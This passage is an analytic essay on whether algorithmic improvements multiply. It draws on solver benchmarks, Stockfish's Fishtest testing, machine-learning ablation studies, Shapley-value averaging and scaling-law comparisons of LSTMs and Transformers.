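More recent progress has been slower. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared solvers from the start and end of that period. The yearly rates below are calculated from their totals and Bixby's. The last column compares the gains on a logarithmic scale, as with Grace's figure.

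| Comparison | Hardware gain | Algorithmic gain | Hardware, per year | Algorithms, per year | Algorithmic gain relative to hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1988–2004 (Bixby) | 1,600 | 3,300 | 59% | 66% | 110% |
| Linear, 2001–2020 (Koch and colleagues) | 20 | 9 | 17% | 12% | 73% |
| Mixed-integer, 2001–2020 (Koch and colleagues) | 20 | 50 | 17% | 23% | 131% |

The slowdown is less certain than the table suggests because the test problems differ. Koch and colleagues also warn that their averages hide very high variance and considerably understate algorithmic progress. New solvers finish many problems within seconds that the old ones couldn't solve, and it's impossible to calculate a speed-up for those problems without an old finishing time. Still, Grace notes that Bixby's data show little progress in linear programming between 2004 and 2011, so at least part of the slowdown is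 probably real.

Progress in hardware and algorithms slowed down together. This would make sense if faster computers help researchers find better methods or make old ideas practical. Bixby says new IBM machines around 1970 let people try methods that would have been unworkable before. But both fields could have slowed for unrelated reasons, and two periods aren't enough to tell.

### Whether the components' gains multiply

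The gains between successive versions always multiply to the total gain. If version 2 is twice as fast as version 1, and version 3 is three times as fast as version 2, then version 3 is six times as fast as version 1. These gains don't measure how much each change would have helped alone or in a different order.

Ablations come closer to an answer. In *Mixed Integer Programming*, Achterberg and Wunderling (2013) switched off the main components of CPLEX one at a time to measure how much each contributed. This updated an analysis Bixby and colleagues had prepared for a 2001 workshop. But multiplying ablation results can give the wrong total, as in the earlier example of the 100-second program.

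In branch-and-bound, solving time is roughly the number of branches times the time per branch, so halving both makes the solver four times as fast. A faster linear programming routine reduces the time per branch, and a better rule for choosing branches reduces their number, so the two gains should multiply.

Other components overlap. Presolve simplifies the problem before the search begins. Cutting planes are extra constraints that exclude fractional plans without excluding any whole-number ones. Both can make the search smaller. If they eliminate some of the same branches, switching off only one understates its value, because the other still eliminates those branches. Cutting planes also enlarge the linear program at each branch, so they reduce the number of branches but make each one slower to solve.

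Bixby's history also contains clear interactions between improvements. Carlton Lemke proposed the dual simplex algorithm in 1954, but for decades programmers used it almost exclusively to re-solve problems inside branch-and-bound. It became a leading general method in the 1990s, alongside better rules for choosing each step and much faster linear algebra. Someone who tested it in 1970 by solving problems from scratch might have concluded that it was of little use.

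Barrier algorithms have created a new bottleneck, a final step called crossover. Their main calculation can run on many processor cores at once, but crossover can't. As machines gain cores, crossover takes up a growing share of the time, so each further improvement to the main calculation helps less. The solver record is good evidence that small changes can add up to very large gains, but this bottleneck makes it weak evidence that forecasters can predict the total by multiplying gains measured separately.

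### New programs on old computers

Multiplying 3,300 by 1,600 also assumes that hardware and software gains don't interact. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, examined this for SAT by running 20-year-old solvers on new computers and modern solvers on 20-year-old computers. They found that algorithmic progress had at least as much impact as hardware progress. If modern solvers had depended heavily on modern processors and memory, they would have done badly on the old machines.

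SAT researchers disagree about how to describe this progress. Marques-Silva and others have said that the field has had no major performance breakthrough in nearly two decades. Biere (2023) challenged that claim with a "SAT Museum" of 24 competition winners from 1992 to 2022 and some other historically interesting solvers, and argued that solvers keep getting faster. Both sides could be right, since small, steady gains can add up to a large improvement without any breakthrough.

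Good engineering can matter as much as new mathematics. Bixby describes a 1980s comparison between LINDO, a linear programming package running on an early IBM personal computer, and another package running on an IBM mainframe. LINDO was 166 times slower on average. The mainframe was about 15 times as fast as the PC, so the remaining factor of about 11 came from differences in the software, even though both packages were mature enough to solve nearly all the same problems.

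### Uneven progress across algorithm families

Solvers are famous partly because they improved so much. In 2010, advisers to the US president wrote that gains from algorithms had vastly exceeded those from processor speed. A popular example is Martin Grötschel's production-planning problem, for which solving speed about doubled every year from 1988 to 2003. Grace thought this example had very likely been chosen to show large speed-ups.

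*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) covers a broader sample, using 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers to trace more than 100 algorithm families. A family is a set of methods for the same problem, such as sorting a list. About half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14 percent improved enough to transform how people could use them. For moderately large problems, between 30 and 43 percent of families improved at least as fast as hardware.

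Sherry and Thompson measured how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, so the gain from a better algorithm depends on that size. A simple way of sorting n items takes about n² steps, and a better one takes about n log₂ n. For a thousand items, the better method needs about 100 times fewer steps, and for a million items, about 50,000 times fewer.

This approach mostly records the replacement of one method by another. It leaves out most of what solver developers do, because halving the time of every step doesn't change how the number of steps grows. So a family that looks stagnant by this measure may still have gained a lot from better programming. But the approach shows that the fast progress in linear programming isn't typical of algorithms in general.

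### How Stockfish accepts a change

Stockfish, a free chess engine developed by volunteers, provides the cleanest record of small changes made one after another. Like most chess engines, it has a search, which looks through possible sequences of moves, and an evaluation, which scores the positions they lead to. Volunteers lend their computers to a public testing system called Fishtest, which can now use tens of thousands of processor cores. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes how a change, or patch, gets into the engine:

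1. A programmer submits one idea. The rules forbid bundling several.
2. Fishtest plays the patched engine against the current one in fast games, with 10 seconds per player plus 0.1 seconds per move.
3. If the patch passes, Fishtest repeats the match with six times as much thinking time.
4. If it passes again, the maintainers review the code. They can still reject a patch that adds a lot of complexity for a small benefit.

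Fishtest compares two hypotheses about a patch, for instance that it adds nothing and that it adds 2 points on an adjusted Elo scale. It plays games until the results are 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. A patch that adds nothing has about a 5 percent chance of passing one stage and about a 1 in 400 chance of passing two.

Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250227-1930* (2025) records a typical small patch, which saved some work in updating Stockfish's neural network. The patched engine won 12,177 games, lost 11,855 and drew 21,824, a gain of about 2.4 Elo points. This estimate is probably a little high, since patches are more likely to pass testing when their results are lucky.

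According to *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the Stockfish project, a 1 percent speed-up adds about 2.1 points in fast games and 1.4 in slower ones. Recent versions benefit less from extra speed, so 2.4 points correspond to a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.01 or 1.02. These gains are much smaller than the factor of 1.2 that Amodei described for AI companies. If they compounded fully, the engine would need about 90 gains of 2 percent, or 180 of 1 percent, to become six times as efficient.

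Fishtest also helps developers remove code, including changes that once helped but that later changes have made redundant. A patch that simplifies the code can pass if it doesn't make the engine measurably weaker. One such patch passed in November 2025 after more than 350,000 games (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20251101-1029*, 2025). In the slower games it won 65,854 and lost 65,873.

Testing one idea at a time could leave the engine at a local optimum, so the rules let a programmer combine two trivial patches that narrowly failed separately. A tuning program can also adjust many numbers in the code at once. Mistakes still get through testing. In May 2026 the developers reverted a patch because its two test results came from different versions of the code.

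### How Stockfish's gains add up

Two patches can each pass testing against the same version and still clash when combined. Developers therefore play the current engine against an older release in tens of thousands of games. In late 2025, the current version's lead in these tests rose from 32 to 45 points within about a month, according to the forum thread *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (2025).

Major Stockfish releases show steady gains. The project reported that version 15 was 36 Elo points stronger than version 14, and that version 16 was up to 50 points stronger than version 15. Version 17 gained up to 46 points, version 18 (January 2026) up to 46, and version 19 (also 2026) up to 44. The small changes clearly don't cancel one another out. It is harder to tell whether their gains add up in full, because lucky test results would make the sum of the patches' individual gains exceed the measured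 total even if the patches didn't interact.

The table below uses two sets of measurements from *Useful data*. The middle column comes from a tournament of very fast games between nine releases. The last column shows how much each version gained from endgame tables, which contain perfect play for positions with six or fewer pieces.

| Stockfish version | Elo gain over previous version | Elo gain from adding endgame tables |
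|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96 | 15.8 |
| 9 | 47 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 57 | 16.2 |
| 11 | 32 | 15.8 |
| 12 | 174 | 7.2 |
| 13 | 71 | 11.1 |
| 14 | 77 | 7.3 |
| 15 | 74 | 2.7 |

Stockfish 12, released in 2020, was the first version to evaluate positions with a small neural network, which took over much of the work of hand-written rules. It gained more than any other release in the table. Stockfish also improved faster afterwards, gaining about 137 points a year between versions 12 and 15, compared with about 58 a year between versions 7 and 11. The search models predict a similar pattern when replacing a major component opens up a new region of possible designs. The switch to neural networks also allowed Stockfish to use a new source of training data, billions of positions from the separate Leela Chess Zero project.

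The network changed how much other components added to the engine's strength. Endgame tables had added about 16 points to every version from 8 to 11, but they added only 2.7 to version 15, presumably because the engine had become better at playing those endings without them. An add-one test of the same tables would therefore have shown a much larger gain in 2018 than in 2022.

Other components became valuable only because of the network. For example, after each move, Stockfish recalculates just the parts of the network that the move affects. When developers switched this off in a 2023 version, the engine ran 46 percent slower and lost about 68 points.

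Stockfish later removed some of its earlier improvements. Version 16 dropped the hand-written evaluation in 2023, along with the many small improvements that programmers had made to it. Version 16.1 added a second, smaller network, and version 19 removed it. Adding up the gains from every patch that passed testing would therefore count a lot of work that is no longer in the engine.

### The size of the gain depends on the match

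Converting Elo into thinking time gives something close to a compute-equivalent gain. In fast games, Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as much time to play as well as Stockfish 17. In slower games it needed about 16 times as much, a figure the developers extrapolated from tests of handicaps up to 8 times. The two releases are a little over three years apart, so efficiency grew about 1.8-fold a year in fast games and 2.4-fold in slow ones.

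One reason for the difference may be that savings in the search multiply with depth. From the starting position, Stockfish 10 examines about 7 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a depth of 20, and about 338 times as many to reach a depth of 49. An 11 percent cut in the branching factor, the average factor by which the number of positions grows with each extra level, is enough to produce the 338-fold gap. However, depth is an imperfect guide to strength, since newer versions skip more moves at the same nominal depth.

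The measured gain also depends on the choice of openings. In slower games with equal time, Stockfish 17 beat Stockfish 14 by 164 Elo points from lopsided openings, but by only 72 from more balanced ones. In a typical test, the engines play each opening twice, swapping colours. From the balanced openings, 62 percent of these pairs ended level, compared with 15 percent from the lopsided ones. As engines approach perfect play, draws can hide real improvements, so testers need harder positions to detect them.

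Fishtest also plays Stockfish only against itself, so a patch that exploits a weakness of the previous version could look better than it is. Gary Linscott, who created Fishtest, pointed out that it relies on self-play in the forum thread *Progress of Stockfish in the LS-ratinglist*, and welcomed independent results showing that Stockfish had also gained against other engines.

### From solvers to general capability

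All these programs have fixed goals. The cheapest plan for a refinery is the same whichever solver finds it, and the rules of chess don't change. Fishtest can detect a gain of 2 points because games take little computation and have clear results. Grace warned that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vaguer ones, especially when developers use the measurements to guide their work. Programmers have no comparable test for whether a change makes an AI system better at judging arguments.

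The choice of examples probably also makes past progress look faster than it was. In its summary of Grace's report, AI Impacts notes that mixed-integer programming drew attention because it had improved so much. Grace recommended giving more weight to competitions and to problems that people had singled out before they knew the results. Sherry and Thompson's sample is broader, but it still comes from problems that textbook authors considered important.

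A huge speed-up may only slightly extend what a program can do. Suppose the time to solve some type of planning problem doubles with every ten extra yes-or-no decisions. A 1,000-fold speed-up, the combined hardware and software gain for mixed-integer programs in Koch and colleagues' comparison, would then let a solver handle about 100 more decisions in the same time. That could be very valuable to an airline, but the solver still couldn't write a timetable from a conversation with the airline's managers, just as a chess engine that gains 600 Elo points can still only play chess.

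Machine learning was the part of Grace's survey closest to modern AI and the hardest to extrapolate. In 2013 she found steeply diminishing gains in accuracy across much of the field. Programs that analyse the grammar of sentences, for example, had improved from about 90 percent accuracy in 1992 to about 93 percent in 2008. But she also recorded a surprising jump in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton's team cut the error rate in an image recognition contest to 15 percent while everyone else was at about 25 percent. Yann LeCun, who had developed the type of network they used, told a correspondent that the method was relatively well established. He attributed the result to a very efficient program for graphics chips, a large dataset and eight months of trying out various tricks.

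## Experiments that combine improvements in machine learning

Hinton's team spent months combining techniques in a single network, but most machine-learning papers report one change to a baseline that the researchers chose themselves. To test whether such gains add up, researchers have to put several changes into one system, remove them again, and tune every version with equal care. The result depends a good deal on how they carry out these steps.

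### Earlier studies, 2009 to 2021

*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) compared a decade of published results on test collections from TREC, an evaluation programme for search systems. It found little evidence of overall improvement, even though dozens of experiments had reported gains, many of them statistically significant. The experiments' baselines were often worse than the median system that had originally taken part in TREC, and only a handful of experiments beat the best original system.

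Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) recount in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* that Armstrong and colleagues switched standard techniques on and off in one search engine and found that the benefits added up on average, though not in every case. Weak baselines were a bigger problem than techniques failing to add up. Kharazmi and colleagues applied six newer techniques to 71 sets of search results of varying quality. A significant gain over a weak baseline poorly predicted a technique's effect on a strong one, and the techniques sometimes made strong baselines worse.

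Language modelling had a similar problem. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) retested the LSTM (long short-term memory), a 1997 network design that reads text one token at a time. An automatic tuner chose its training settings, which took about 1,500 trials for one model. The tuned LSTM, with 24 million parameters, reached a perplexity of 58.3 on a standard set of newspaper text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Two newer designs had published scores of 65.4 and 62.4. With the same tuning and number of parameters, they improved to 62.2 and 59.7, still worse than the LSTM.

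Results were more encouraging in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six improvements to DQN, a program that learns to play Atari video games. Scores were medians over 57 games, on a scale where random play gets 0 percent and a human expert gets 100. DQN scored 79 percent, the best version with a single improvement scored 164, and the combination, also called Rainbow, scored 223. Rainbow matched DQN's best score after 7 million frames of play, while a full training run used 200 million. All the versions ran at similar speeds, so the compute-equivalent gain may have been as high as 29.

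Hessel and colleagues then removed the improvements one at a time. Performance fell sharply without prioritised replay, which makes the program revisit the experiences it has most to learn from. But removing double Q-learning, which corrects overestimates of future rewards, made little difference, even though adding it to DQN had raised the median score from 79 to 117 percent. Hessel and colleagues suggest that another part of Rainbow, which kept predicted rewards within a fixed range, was already preventing these overestimates.

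*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested published changes one at a time on a Transformer with 223 million parameters, keeping the training settings almost constant. Only 15 of the 51 variants finished pre-training with a lower loss than the baseline, seven of them by less than 0.02. Five of the 15 were versions of a gated activation function, and a model can use only one of these in the same place. Even a list of real improvements can therefore overstate how many can be combined in one system.

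### Taking a modern Transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues ran the most relevant ablations on language models. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older one. For each version, they tried at least three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version could reach. At that loss, a model typically gives the right token a probability of only about 0.5 percent.

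| Component | Modern choice | Older choice | Gain from the modern choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through the network | Before each block | After each block | 1.87 |
| Type of normalisation | RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters | AdamW | SGD | 1.67 |
| Position encoding, which marks the order of the tokens | Rotary | Sinusoidal | 1.44 |
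| Activation function, a nonlinear step inside each block | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Cosine | Inverse square root or linear | Less than 1.05 |

Next, they built a "Retro" Transformer that went back to the older normalisation, position encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule all at once, but kept AdamW. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern Transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one. It was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM:

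| Comparison | Predicted by multiplying | Measured from fitted curves | Measured from individual training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retro to modern Transformer | 3.55 | 1.33 | 2.7 |
| LSTM to modern Transformer | 21.7 | 7.9 | 5.9 |

The LSTM comparison adds little independent evidence. Its prediction of 21.7 is the same 3.55 multiplied by a gain of about 6.1 for the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, so the shortfall in the second row mostly repeats the one in the first.

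The size of the shortfall also depends on the method. Gundlach and colleagues emphasise the figures of 1.33 and 7.9, which come from curves fitted to their best results across many model sizes, and give the figures from individual runs in a footnote. But they fitted the curves only to results above 10^16 FLOP, and a Transformer needs only about 10^15 FLOP to reach a loss of 5.3, so the 1.33 comes from extending the curves below the range of the data. The method behind the 2.7 is closer to the one they used to measure the separate gains, so the 2.7 is probably the fairer comparison. On a logarithmic scale, 2.7 is more than three quarters of the predicted gain, while 1.33 is less than a quarter.

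### Removing a part and adding a part

With this kind of measurement, the shortfall is a sign that the improvements strengthen one another, not that they overlap and bring diminishing returns.

If adding part A alone to an old system multiplies its efficiency by a, and adding part B alone multiplies it by b, then adding both multiplies it by a × b × s, where s is the synergy factor. This factor is greater than 1 if each part makes the other more effective and less than 1 if their gains overlap.

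Suppose improvements A and B multiply the old system's efficiency by a and b separately, and by abs together, where s is the effect of their interaction. In an add-one design, researchers add each improvement separately to the old system and measure gains of a and b, which multiply to ab. In a leave-one-out design, they remove each improvement separately from the finished system (an ablation). Removing A lowers efficiency from abs to b times the old system's, so A seems to be worth as. In the same way, B seems to be worth bs. Multiplying these gives abs², which is s times the true total.

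| | Gain from A | Gain from B | Product | Example with a = b = 1.2 and s = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one | a | b | ab | 1.44 |
| True total | | | abs | 1.8 |
| Leave-one-out | as | bs | abs² | 2.25 |

As with the 100-second program, multiplying leave-one-out gains overstates the combined gain when the parts reinforce one another and understates it when they overlap. Gundlach and colleagues removed parts from a finished system, so their result suggests that the parts of a modern Transformer work better together, and that replacing just one makes the others less effective. Their comparison with a Model T engine in a modern car describes the same situation. But they also call the gains "sub-multiplicative", which could easily lead a reader to think that the parts overlap.

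The algebra also helps in choosing between totals of 1.33 and 2.7. If parts interact only in pairs, the true total is the geometric mean of the add-one product and the leave-one-out product, however many parts there are. A total of 1.33 would then imply an add-one product of 1.33²/3.55, or 0.5, so at least one of the four changes would have made the Retro Transformer worse if added alone. A total of 2.7 implies an add-one product of 2.1, which is easier to believe. Narang and colleagues found that SwiGLU and RMSNorm each helped when added separately to an older kind of Transformer, although that model already had normalisation before each block.

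Because of synergy, a forecaster shouldn't multiply ablation results. Synergy also makes the finished system better than the add-one gains would have suggested, so early tests may have undervalued some of the changes. Early tests can also overvalue a change. Double Q-learning had a large add-one gain but contributed little to the complete Rainbow system.

A technique can also help in one setting and hurt in another. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which makes it harder for the network to memorise a small dataset. When Melis and colleagues removed one form of dropout from their best LSTM, its perplexity rose from 58.3 to 64.5. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs on a much larger collection of web text, where memorisation is less of a problem. With the dropout settings that Melis and colleagues had recommended, a small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5, compared with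 5.9 without dropout, which made its perplexity about 1.8 times as high.

### Combining model recipes with datasets

Patel and Han took one model recipe and one dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained all 49 combinations. Because these include old, new and mixed pairs, the experiment can in principle show whether improvements in recipes and data overlap or reinforce each other. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered.

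With 10^19 FLOP of training compute, better data gave a total efficiency gain of 12.0 times and better recipes gave 3.7 times. If these gains were independent, together they would make training about 44 times as efficient. But the joint gain was 1.57 times a year, which compounds to only about 15 times over six years. Patel and Han's one-standard-deviation error bars put this total between about 11 and 20 times.

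To interpret this gap, we need to know what they held fixed in the separate comparisons:

- If they compared the datasets using the 2019 recipe, and the recipes using the 2019 dataset, these are add-one gains. A joint gain below the product would then mean that better data and better recipes overlap.
- If they used the 2025 recipe and the 2025 dataset instead, these are leave-one-out gains, and the same gap would mean that data and recipes help one another.
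- If they compared the datasets using the 2019 recipe and the recipes using the 2025 dataset, the two comparisons form a single path from the oldest pair to the newest. The gains should then multiply to the joint gain, whatever the interactions. A gap could come only from noise, or from gains that differ between levels of performance.

In their write-up, Patel and Han specify both ends of the joint comparison, but not which recipe and dataset they held fixed in the separate comparisons. The gap is therefore a good reason not to multiply 12.0 by 3.7, but we can't tell from it whether the gains from data and recipes overlap.

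Separate recipe and data effects explained 88 percent of the variance in scores, which is also weaker evidence of independence than it sounds. If scores rise with the logarithm of compute and each year brings an equal improvement, a smooth interaction large enough to turn a 44-fold gain into a 15-fold one would account for only about 3 percent of the variance. This is because the interaction would have a large effect only at the corners of the grid. The unexplained 12 percent could easily include such an interaction as well as noise.

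In at least one clear case, a training recipe's performance depended on the dataset. Patel and Han's version of the GPT-3 recipe became unstable during training on the Pile, which mixes web pages with scientific papers, computer code and legal documents. A single average gain can be misleading for a recipe that fails on one dataset but works on others.

### Optimisers retested with fair tuning

Optimisers are a good test of published gains because researchers have proposed so many. AdamW has been the standard optimiser for language models, and a series of papers have claimed that alternatives train them 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimiser separately. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW,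 and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were only about 1.1 times as fast.

Much of the difference came from weak baselines. Several earlier papers had used AdamW with settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe could make training twice as fast for a 100-million-parameter model.

Many of the real improvements are also alternatives to one another. Muon, Soap and Kron all adjust a whole matrix of parameters together, instead of adjusting each one separately. Each trained models with up to 520 million parameters about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, and with plenty of data they all reached similar losses. A developer would normally choose only one of them, and so would gain a factor of about 1.3, rather than the 2.2 that comes from multiplying the three gains together.

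The best optimiser depends on other settings, such as batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that Muon beat an optimiser called Mars, while another group found the reverse at about the same time. Wen, Hall and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the other group's much smaller batches. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that AdamW became unstable as batches grew, while Muon kept a lower loss with two to three times the usual batch size on a model with 30 billion parameters. Muon may therefore be more useful to a company that wants large batches to spread training over many chips.

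Muon's value also depends on how developers control the size of the parameters. The usual method, weight decay, shrinks them slightly at every step. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) replaced weight decay with Hyperball, which fixes the overall size of each parameter matrix and of each update. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, this raised Muon's advantage over standard AdamW from about 10 percent to 20–30 percent.

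The two changes combined differently on a public benchmark that fixes the model and data and counts the training steps. These are the numbers of steps needed to reach a loss of about 3.28:

| | Weight decay | Hyperball |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 5,625 | 4,875 |
| Muon | 3,325 | 3,325 |

Adding Hyperball to Adam made training 1.15 times as fast, and switching from Adam to Muon made it 1.69 times as fast. If these gains were independent, combining them would make training 1.95 times as fast. Muon with Hyperball was also 1.69 times as fast as Adam, with a very slightly lower loss. This comparison is rough because the Adam baseline comes from a single run. But Hyperball clearly helped Muon in the larger model and barely helped it here, so even a single pair of changes may not have a fixed synergy factor.

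The ranking can also depend on whether researchers compare optimizers on equal data or equal training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) tested two language models and two image models. Muon always did better than AdamW with the same amount of data, but AdamW did better on language with the same training time, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of it. The extra time depends partly on how Muon is programmed, since Wen, Hall and colleagues cite implementations that keep it below 10 percent. Muon's performance also dropped more than AdamW's when the experimenters picked settings at random, so a team with little time for tuning might be better off with AdamW.

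### Tuning, noise and model size

Poor tuning can look like synergy. Developers choose a modern model's settings to suit its modern parts, so if someone replaces one part and keeps most of the settings, the model may do worse simply because the settings no longer fit. Gundlach and colleagues adjusted only the learning rate in their ablations. If bad settings exaggerated each of four gains by 10 percent, the product of those gains would be 46 percent too high. The Retro Transformer would also do worse with bad settings, but that would affect the measured total only once. Some of the gap between 3.55 and 2.7 may therefore come from tuning rather than from the parts.

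More tuning doesn't make every idea work, though. Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, a design that applies the same block repeatedly. Only two beat their first attempt. The best reduced the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the 2.182 that the ordinary Transformer reached after the same number of steps.

Noise matters because many gains are small. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 newer Transformer modifications on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Changing only the random numbers used in training moved the baseline's average benchmark score by about 0.2 percentage points. Only two modifications produced a statistically significant improvement after correction for the number of comparisons. Without such a correction, 19 useless changes would have about a 62 percent chance of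 producing at least one apparent success.

Lucky results inflate published gains, just as they inflate the gains of Stockfish patches. If ten independent changes each have a true gain of 1.05x but a published gain of 1.10x, multiplying the published figures gives 2.6x, while the true combined gain is 1.6x.

In Zhao and colleagues' results, the gains from two changes may also overlap. Both changes affect attention, the step in which a Transformer combines information from different tokens. QK-Norm rescales some of the numbers in that step, and Selective Attention helps the model ignore distracting tokens. In a model with 3 billion parameters, QK-Norm alone raised the average score by 1.4 points and Selective Attention alone raised it by 1.1, but both together raised it by only 1.2. Similarly, in the smaller model, each change alone added about 0.5 points and both together added 0.2. However,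 each score comes from a single run. If the larger model's baseline scored low by chance, all the gains over it would be too high, and the two changes would seem to overlap more than they really do.

Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. HybridNorm, one of the two changes that passed Zhao and colleagues' test, made training collapse in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters, although different settings might have prevented this. The other seven promising variants still beat the baseline at that size, but their ranking changed. Gundlach and colleagues' ablations used a model nearly a thousand times smaller. Their scaling experiments suggest that the changes made to Transformers since 2017 give a similar gain at different sizes, whereas the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grows with compute.

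A small increase in loss can also accompany a large drop in capability. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the usual attention formula with Sigmoid Attention, the loss rose by only 2.4 percent, but the average benchmark score fell by 16 percentage points. Researchers who measure only loss could therefore think that two changes combine well even when benchmarks would show that they combine badly.

### Averaging over the order of changes

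The gain from an improvement depends on which others are already present, so one remedy is to average its gain over every possible order of adding them. This average is called the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. For compute-equivalent gains, the right average is the geometric mean.

In the earlier example, A contributes a factor of 1.2 if it comes first and 1.5 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is √(1.2 × 1.5), or about 1.34. B has the same value, and the two multiply to the measured total of 1.8. Shapley values always multiply to the measured total, whether the improvements reinforce one another or overlap.

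Gundlach and colleagues used a simpler correction, shrinking all the separate gains by the same proportion on a logarithmic scale until their product matched the measured 1.33. This reduces the combined gain of the two normalisation changes from about 2.04 to 1.17. But it assumes that interactions reduce every part's contribution in the same proportion, whereas a Shapley calculation could show that one pair of parts accounted for most of the discrepancy.

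Testing every combination of changes is difficult because the number of systems to train doubles with each added change. Four changes have 16 combinations, few enough to train for a model with 3.6 million parameters. Rainbow's six improvements have 64. A full training run on one game took about ten days on one graphics chip, so testing every combination on all 57 games would have taken one chip about 100 years. Twenty changes have more than a million combinations. Researchers can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which changes can be added, or use smaller tasks. But the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites later work on Rainbow suggesting that the parts can interact differently on smaller tasks.

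Shapley values also describe only the set of changes that researchers tested. If someone adds a new part that does the same job as A, A's value will fall. Reporting the add-one and leave-one-out gains side by side may be more useful to a forecaster. A part that helps the old system but contributes little to the finished one probably overlaps with newer parts. A part that helps only in the finished system depends on the parts around it, so a laboratory that tested it too early might have discarded it.

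## Improvements whose value depends on computing scale

Some algorithmic changes save the same share of compute in every training run, while others save a larger share as runs grow, and a few save a smaller share. A laboratory can therefore discard a good idea by testing it on too small a model. Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments suggest that most of the efficiency gained in language-model training up to 2023 came from two changes whose benefits grew with compute.

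### Shifting a scaling curve or making it steeper

As training compute C increases, a model's loss L usually follows a curve of this form:

L − E = A × C^(−α)

E is again the floor, and A and α are fitted constants. This is a power law, so it is a straight line on a graph where each step along either axis is a factor of ten, and α is how steeply the line falls.

If a new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 2 at every budget, it reaches with compute C what the old method reached with 2C. This divides A by 2^α and leaves α unchanged, so the new line runs parallel to the old one. If α is 0.093, A falls by about 6 percent.

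A change in α changes the slope of the line. When α is 0.067, ten times as much compute removes 14 percent of the loss above the floor, and when α is 0.093, it removes 19 percent. The gap between the two lines widens as compute grows, so the compute-equivalent gain keeps rising even if nobody changes the method again. The steeper line may also start out higher, in which case the method that is better at large scale does worse in small experiments.

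### LSTMs and Transformers at increasing sizes

To see whether the Transformer shifted the line or tilted it, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. Every run used 40 tokens per parameter. For each design they first tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes in short runs, then fitted a formula that set the learning rate for the full runs. The largest runs took roughly 1 × 10^17 to 2 × 10^17 FLOP. After subtracting a floor of 1.9 from the loss, they fitted a line to each design's best results from 10^16 FLOP upwards:

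| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The Transformer lines are clearly steeper than the LSTM lines. The LSTM's disadvantage grows from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gap of about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared.

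The two Transformer lines are nearly parallel. Taken literally, the fits imply that the gain from changes made since 2017 slightly less than doubles when compute increases a millionfold. Gundlach and colleagues treat this gain as constant. Replacing the older optimiser SGD with AdamW also left the slope almost unchanged.

We can work out the gain at any budget from the fits. An LSTM trained with C matches a modern Transformer trained with T when

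39.7 × C^(−0.067) = 86.2 × T^(−0.093)

Solving for T and dividing C by the result gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C/T = C^0.2796 / 4,170

This starts from the LSTM's budget and asks how much less a Transformer would need. We could also start from the Transformer's budget and ask how much more an LSTM would need, which gives larger numbers:

| Budget (FLOP) | Gain if this is the LSTM's budget | Gain if this is the Transformer's budget |
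|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7 | 15 |
| 10^18 | 26 | 91 |
| 10^22 | 340 | 3,250 |

Both columns describe the same pair of lines, and they would be identical if the gain were constant. A Transformer with 3 × 10^19 FLOP matches an LSTM with 10^22, but an LSTM would need about 3 × 10^25 to match a Transformer with 10^22.

The bottom row is very sensitive to the exponents, which the paper gives to three decimal places. Because of rounding alone, the 340 could be anything from about 200 to 565, and the 3,250 anything from about 1,400 to 7,400.

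### Dividing compute between parameters and data

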